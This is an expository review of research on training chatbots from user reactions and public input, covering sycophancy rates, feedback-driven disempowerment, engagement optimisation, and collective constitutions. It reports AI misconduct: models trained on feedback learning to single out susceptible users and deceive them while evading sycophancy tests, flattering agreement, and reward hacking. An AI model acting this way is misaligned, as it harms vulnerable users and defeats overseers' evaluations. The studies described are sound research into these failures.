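In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. A language model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each risk. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings.

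The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Risk | What a severe case looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user lets Claude make many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

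Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

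The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Training a model on these ratings alone could therefore reward it for such conversations.

The pattern changed when the conversation showed signs that harm had actually occurred. Users who seemed to have acted against their own values, or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, gave fewer thumbs-up than average. This is partly true by definition, because one of the signs was that the user expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

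These comparisons are limited because people choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic thinks they are more likely to do so when it was especially good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so we can't tell which reply prompted it. The same person might also have given a thumbs-up to a more careful answer. However, the researchers found the same pattern within different topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

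According to Sharma and colleagues, the ratings may capture what pleases people in the short term and miss what they would endorse later. Alternatively, the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Users often asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. The researchers point out that deferring isn't necessarily bad. A tired parent who asks Claude to choose a birthday present and write the card may want someone else to decide, and would be annoyed by a system that kept asking about their values.

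Some people regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them, which supports the short-term reading, at least in those cases. Where nobody expressed regret, the ratings fit both readings, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. The distinction matters less for false beliefs, because someone may sincerely want Claude to make up their mind for them but presumably doesn't want to end up believing something false.

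The researchers also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave it sets of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited risky answers, and checked which reply it scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't much change how common risky replies were. This is better than the thumbs ratings might lead us to expect, but it means training with this reward model wouldn't fix the problem either.

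### Accurate chatbots and popular ones

*Who's in Charge?* could not compare different replies to the same person. An experiment published in November 2026 came closer by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different levels of sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, by changing its instructions. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

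All four did about equally well on ordinary exam-style questions. The differences appeared when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct after being challenged | Average gain in people's writing scores (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 |

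In one study, 200 Americans each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. On average, they rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions.

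In the other study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. The last column of the table shows how much their writing improved. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality between chatbots, so usefulness doesn't explain why the more agreeable ones were more popular. But the emails were simple, and a harder task might have shown a difference.

This result doesn't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests without human users. The accurate version may also have disagreed more coldly, and the experiment can't separate dislike of its tone from dislike of being contradicted. If people disliked the tone, developers could change it without making the model less accurate.

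The sycophantic versions didn't get significantly better ratings than the one with no special instructions. People therefore seem to reward agreement only up to a point. Still, a developer choosing among the four by ratings alone would reject the most accurate one.

### Treating some users differently

Average ratings can also hide what happens to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn thumbs-up from simulated users, some of whom were easy to win over with bad advice. The models learned to recognise these users from what the users revealed about themselves, and behaved badly towards them while treating everyone else properly. This happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

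Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the change. Extra safety training and filtering helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler forms of the same behaviour. Because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. It also used models that are now old. Still, it shows why a developer shouldn't rely on average ratings. If a chatbot treats 98% of people well and harms the other 2%, who give it a thumbs-up anyway, its average rating will be excellent.

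### Are users better judges than paid raters?

The best argument for using people's reactions is that the usual alternative is also flawed. Developers have traditionally paid annotators to compare replies according to written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that these annotators' judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about, because researchers set the guidelines. An annotator also has to guess which reply would help a stranger who asks about a family quarrel, while the stranger may know.

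This is a reasonable criticism of annotators, but hearts are also a narrow sample, because they are rare and tend to cluster in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who gets a correct answer about tax and closes the app leaves no reaction. Users also rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right, so Meta's reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals.

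*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, allows a rough comparison of the two groups. It covers three collections of human choices between replies. In the first, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. The second contains votes by users of Chatbot Arena, and the third contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values. A language model judged how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound.

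The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | Crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users | Annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Sound factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Unsound claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
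| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, people favoured agreement only slightly, and mostly where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the simple claim that people train chatbots to flatter them. Paid crowdworkers also favoured agreement slightly more than Chatbot Arena's users did, which gives some support to the defence of users.

But the users favoured agreement most where it could do the most damage. They often preferred the reply that backed an unsound moral claim, and they favoured agreement more when more was at stake, whereas the crowdworkers favoured it less. The three groups saw different prompts and replies, and some figures for particular kinds of claim may rest on little more than a hundred comparisons, so the exact gaps could change. Voting on Chatbot Arena is also more deliberate than quickly tapping a heart.

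The defence therefore seems right that paid raters can miss what users want, but wrong if it means users' reactions should replace those raters. Reactions are most useful on matters users can judge, such as whether a reply was too long or had an irritating tone. They are least useful when the user is mistaken, because the person rating the reply is then the one who needs correcting. The annotators in five countries didn't favour agreement with unsound moral claims, so paying people for their judgements doesn't necessarily produce flattery.

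Replacing people's reactions as the reward wouldn't remove every cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models and found that placing a description of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without any further training. In another test, they trained a small model on grades that a language model gave to replies. When the grading instructions stressed qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, the small model's inappropriate agreement increased modestly.

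### How companies use reactions now

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (March 2026) describe how Meta used reactions more cautiously to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They consider users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward, even after heavy filtering, so they rely mainly on trained annotators. They tried predicting five kinds of reaction, including hearts and thumbs-down, but used only two: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions only to help select training examples.

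But the annotators still ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each new version by how much people used it. Seven of the eight versions it released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement, and in the best case active users' engagement rose by 19.4%. A chatbot can therefore learn to hold users' attention even if its developer hardly uses their reactions as a reward.

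The other version shows that reward models based on annotators' judgements can be hacked too. Meta's reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, which is unusually high. Yet active users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and the chatbot had begun to overuse emojis. Meta now treats a figure above 65% as a warning sign. The rule is sensible, but it protects engagement, and Meta would have had less reason to investigate if the emojis had kept people chatting longer.

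OpenAI said in 2025 that it would change how it used feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it measures this or how much weight it now gives to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Anthropic has described using rated conversations to look for faults. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people wanted advice about their lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was also more likely to give in when people argued with it. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back in similar ways, and trained newer models on them. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's written principles, so the grades didn't depend on users' approval.

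Anthropic then took real conversations that people had shared by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and picked ones in which older models had been sycophantic. It gave a new model the first part of each conversation, as if the new model had written the earlier replies, and checked whether it would continue to be sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things had changed between the two models. The grader was also a version of Claude, which may share some of the faults it was looking for. But this test doesn't count a thumbs-up in a reply's favour, so a conversation shared by a user who liked bad advice can help Anthropic find that advice.

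## How can traces be combined with asking people?

Traces are plentiful but ambiguous, while people's answers are clearer but expensive to collect. Most attempts to combine the two use a few answers to interpret or overrule a much larger number of traces.

### Using one clear signal to interpret the rest

Twitter used to send people notifications about tweets it predicted they would like, with a button labelled "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used this button as an "anchor" for working out what more ambiguous reactions meant. They assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value, so if people often press it after a certain reaction, that reaction is weaker evidence that they valued the tweet.

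Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose Twitter sends 100,000 notifications, and people value half of them and press "See less often" on 2% of the rest. They click on 10,000 notifications and press "See less often" on 140 of those. If the 2% rate also holds for the unwanted notifications they clicked on, there were 7,000 of these, so people valued only 30% of what they clicked on. Since they valued 50% of all notifications, a click would be evidence that a person didn't value the notification.

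But people often have to look at a tweet to find out they don't want it, so they are more likely to press the button after clicking. If they press it on 4% of the unwanted notifications they click on, the 140 presses imply that they clicked on only 3,500 unwanted notifications and valued the other 65% of what they clicked on.

The real data gave similar figures. Using three days of reactions to notifications, Milli and colleagues estimated that people valued 32% of the tweets they clicked on if the model ignored this link between clicking and the button, and 65% if the model included it. The full model gave these estimates:

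| What the person did | Probability that they valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification in the app | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Liked it | 95% |
| Retweeted it | 96% |
| Stayed on it for more than 20 seconds | 99% |

The model can also account for combinations of reactions. The probability was 91% if someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, but only 64% if they clicked on it inside the app and then stayed a long time, presumably because they were already using Twitter. A ranking that gives each reaction a fixed number of points can't capture this difference.

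The weak point is the assumptions used to estimate how often people click on tweets they don't value. The researchers assumed that people valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. They warn that an algorithm designed to get clicks will get more of them for reasons unrelated to value, so some of the bias in engagement can return.

The button also can't correct for impulse, because someone hooked on arguments may never ask to see fewer of them. This may be why replies score 93% here, although Epstein and colleagues later found that the posts people replied to on X had almost no relationship with their values. "Value" in the model means little more than not wanting to see less of something. Milli and colleagues checked that the order of the reactions looked sensible, but didn't compare their estimates with survey answers. A platform could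 make that comparison by asking a random sample of users whether a particular tweet was worth their time, and then use the answers as the anchor.

### Asking for reasons as well as choices

In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked people to divide 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices. Of the 1,376 who took part, 876 gave at least one reason. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used the results to compare ways of ranking five values for each person. Annotators had already labelled the values in the written reasons.

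Suppose a participant called Femke gives 70 points to letting residents produce their own energy and 30 to large-scale generation in a few places. The software scores her choices by adding each policy's points to every value that participants often mentioned when explaining their support for that policy. Femke also writes that she wants to decide for herself what goes on her roof, which expresses self-determination.

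| Value | Score from her points | Score after using her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 30 |
| Leadership (someone taking charge) | 70 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 70 | 70 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 70, and first in the tie |

Participants had linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so it gets 100 points from everybody and comes first, or joint first, in every ranking based on choices alone. When Femke mentions self-determination in her reason, the software stops counting her 70 points towards the values that had outranked it, then uses the reason again to break the tie. The new ranking is better, but leadership still comes joint second, even though Femke didn't mention it and seems to want the opposite, because the method only lowers values that had scored higher than the one she mentioned.

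Two evaluators read a sample of participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed with each other, the method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. Using reasons alone worked almost as well as the combination.

The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. They had also read the reasons that the better methods used, so the result shows only that the software interprets people roughly as another reader would. Nobody asked the participants whether either interpretation was right.

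Liscio and colleagues would like software to contact the people whose choices and reasons disagree most, check whether it has misread them, and give them a chance to reconsider. The researchers simulated the checking by giving a language model the correct labels for those people's reasons, in batches, to see how quickly it improved. The model improved no faster than when they picked people at random.

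One likely cause is that the strategy tended to pick people who had written very little. A single short reason leaves most values tied, so the resulting ranking looks very different from one based on points, but the reason gives the model little to learn from. Disagreement was also too common to be informative, since the average distance between the two rankings was 8 out of a possible 20.

For now, an organiser who can ask a few hundred follow-up questions may as well ask a random sample of people, which would also be more representative. The simulation couldn't test whether people would change their choices or their reasons when they saw the conflict, and finding that out may be the more valuable part of asking.

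The method also puts people's stated reasons ahead of their choices. This seems sensible in a consultation, because people have thought about their answers, but it is riskier where they want to look good. If someone gives all their points to the cheapest policy but writes about protecting nature, the software will base its estimate of their values on what they wrote.

### Letting users choose the values in their feed

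A platform can also leave the ranking of values to each user. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model scored posts from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, and users could give each value a weight from −1 to 1:

**post's score = sum of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post), over all 19 values**

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post raising money for a sick neighbour, rated 5 for caring and 0 for wealth, scores 5. A post by a businessman who thanks his staff for record profits, rated 4 for caring and 6 for wealth, scores 1. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first.

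The researchers tested whether people would notice the difference. In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, and a browser extension collected posts from their feeds. Each person then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds with 20 posts each. One feed was in X's usual order, and the other put posts expressing one of that person's top values first. People correctly picked the feed with more of that value 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better with caring (90%) than with freedom to determine one's own actions (62%) or avoiding upsetting others (47%).

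In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 62% of the time. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they actually recognised their settings about 45% of the time after changing one slider and 23% after changing several. So people who had changed several values usually couldn't see the effect.

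What people want to read also differs from what they value. Among the 47 participants who could change all 19 sliders, the correlation between their settings and their questionnaire answers averaged 0.39. A man who cares about tradition may go on X for jokes, so even a perfect estimate of his values wouldn't fully predict the feed he wants.

In X's existing feeds, pleasure and novelty were the strongest values. Values focused on oneself averaged 4.14 on a measure that gave more weight to posts near the top, compared with 1.55 for values focused on other people or society. When participants used the sliders, values such as caring and equality rose most, and the new order was almost uncorrelated with X's (rank correlation 0.06).

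The paper presents this as support for the idea that ranking by engagement favours individualistic values. But it didn't compare X's feed with an unranked one, and people may simply post more about having fun than about being humble. Epstein and colleagues came closer to that comparison by using posts from accounts people followed, and found that X promoted tradition and obeying rules. The two results are compatible, because a feed can be full of entertainment even if its ranking boosts posts about tradition.

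People can recognise a feed without preferring it, and neither experiment measured whether they were happier with the new feed or would keep using it. They might also filter out everyone who disagrees with them. As one remedy, the paper suggests limiting how far a user can move a value away from what is typical in the population, so the platform would still need to estimate the population's values.

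### Asking the public how AI should behave

A general-purpose chatbot needs default behaviour for people who never adjust its settings. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to help set it. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges replies against a written list of principles, the "constitution", and the developer trains the model on those judgements.

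In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't fulfil, such as reporting crimes to the police. From the remaining 275 statements, they selected those with the widest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

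The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both did equally well on maths and language tests, and people who chatted with them found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When someone asked if the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, whereas the other refused to answer.

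On OpinionQA, the benchmark of survey questions that Bhattacharyya and colleagues later used to evaluate training on ads, the model with the public's constitution scored two to three points lower for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the impartiality that a sample of Americans had asked for. The benchmark scores a model on how well its answers match Americans' opinions, so a model that keeps its opinions to itself scores lower. A developer who trains a model to match public opinion may therefore be giving the public something it doesn't want.

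However, the researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow each principle. The public's constitution also doesn't specify what to do when two principles conflict. Participants mostly agreed, with a gap of about 75 percentage points between "agree" and "disagree" votes on the median statement. But it is easier to agree that a chatbot should be respectful than to agree on what it should say about abortion.

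For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead asked people about specific replies. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their rankings. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

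The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read the Spec, so this agreement may partly reflect that training. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

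The refusal is defensible, since participants compared replies to one prompt at a time and had little reason to think about mass persuasion. But the exercise was a consultation rather than a vote, because OpenAI decided which disagreements would change the rules and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), a follow-up study, examined why people preferred certain replies. Participants in the original study had also rated criteria for a good reply to each prompt, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the American economy, they wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. *CoVal* condensed these ratings into about four criteria per prompt.

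They then asked 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before, to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores on the criteria, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons. As with posts and county-level well-being, the scores predicted the group's average better than individual choices.

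Because the criteria are in plain language, readers can see why a model lost points and argue about whether it should have, which is an advantage over thumbs-up ratings. But the prompts were artificial. OpenAI could use chat records to choose questions that reflect what people actually ask, and then let people's answers determine what counts as a good reply. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

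### From individual values to a group's

All of this leaves the problem of combining people who disagree. Poststratification settles how many people of each kind to count but not how to reach a compromise between them. Liscio and colleagues refer to work by Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) for this step. Their method finds the group value that minimises

**|distance from person 1|ᵖ + |distance from person 2|ᵖ + …**

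With *p* = 1, this is the utilitarian rule from the COVID-19 consultation example. As *p* increases, large distances count for more, until the rule becomes the egalitarian one.

Suppose Ada, Bo and Cem each say how much weight a chatbot should put on frankness, with the rest going to tact. Ada says 0.2, Bo 0.3 and Cem 1.0.

| Rule | Group's weight on frankness | Distance from Ada, Bo and Cem | Total distance |
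|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total agreement (*p* = 1) | 0.3 | 0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| In between (*p* = 2) | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Protect the worst-off (*p* → ∞) | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.1 |

Cem's answer has little effect under the top rule, which would give the same result if he had said 0.4. The bottom rule brings the chatbot closer to him but moves it further from Ada and Bo. Its result also doesn't depend on how many people give each answer, so adding a million people who agree with Bo would leave it at 0.6.

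That is a serious problem when the individual scores come from traces. Estimates for individuals are noisy, and in a large population the most extreme ones will often belong to people the software has misread. A rule that protects the person furthest away could therefore protect someone whose score is wrong, or a fake account.

Protecting groups instead of individuals reduces this problem. Huang and colleagues did this when selecting principles for the public's constitution. Software sorted voters into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was about 0.72.

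Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agree with a statement, it has 87% support overall but scores only 0.59, so it is left out. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included, although slightly fewer people agree with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern the model. Multiplying the shares only partly answers this objection, because it lets a large minority block a principle but not add one that the majority doesn't support. The constitution includes accessibility for disabled people because most other participants supported it too. A minority too small to form its own group in the software can't block a principle either.

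Counting how strongly people feel gives small groups more influence. In the fuller version of *CoVal*, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that only its author has rated, at 10, gets the same weight as one that 16 people rate 5 on average. This helps minorities but also rewards exaggeration.

The shorter version keeps only highly rated criteria that are supposed to be compatible, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four criteria is that the chatbot should not express personal opinions, and another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These seem to conflict, yet in the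 researchers' scoring, replies from two versions of GPT-5 met both. The scoring looks generous, since both replies left blanks for the parent to fill in with the family's beliefs.
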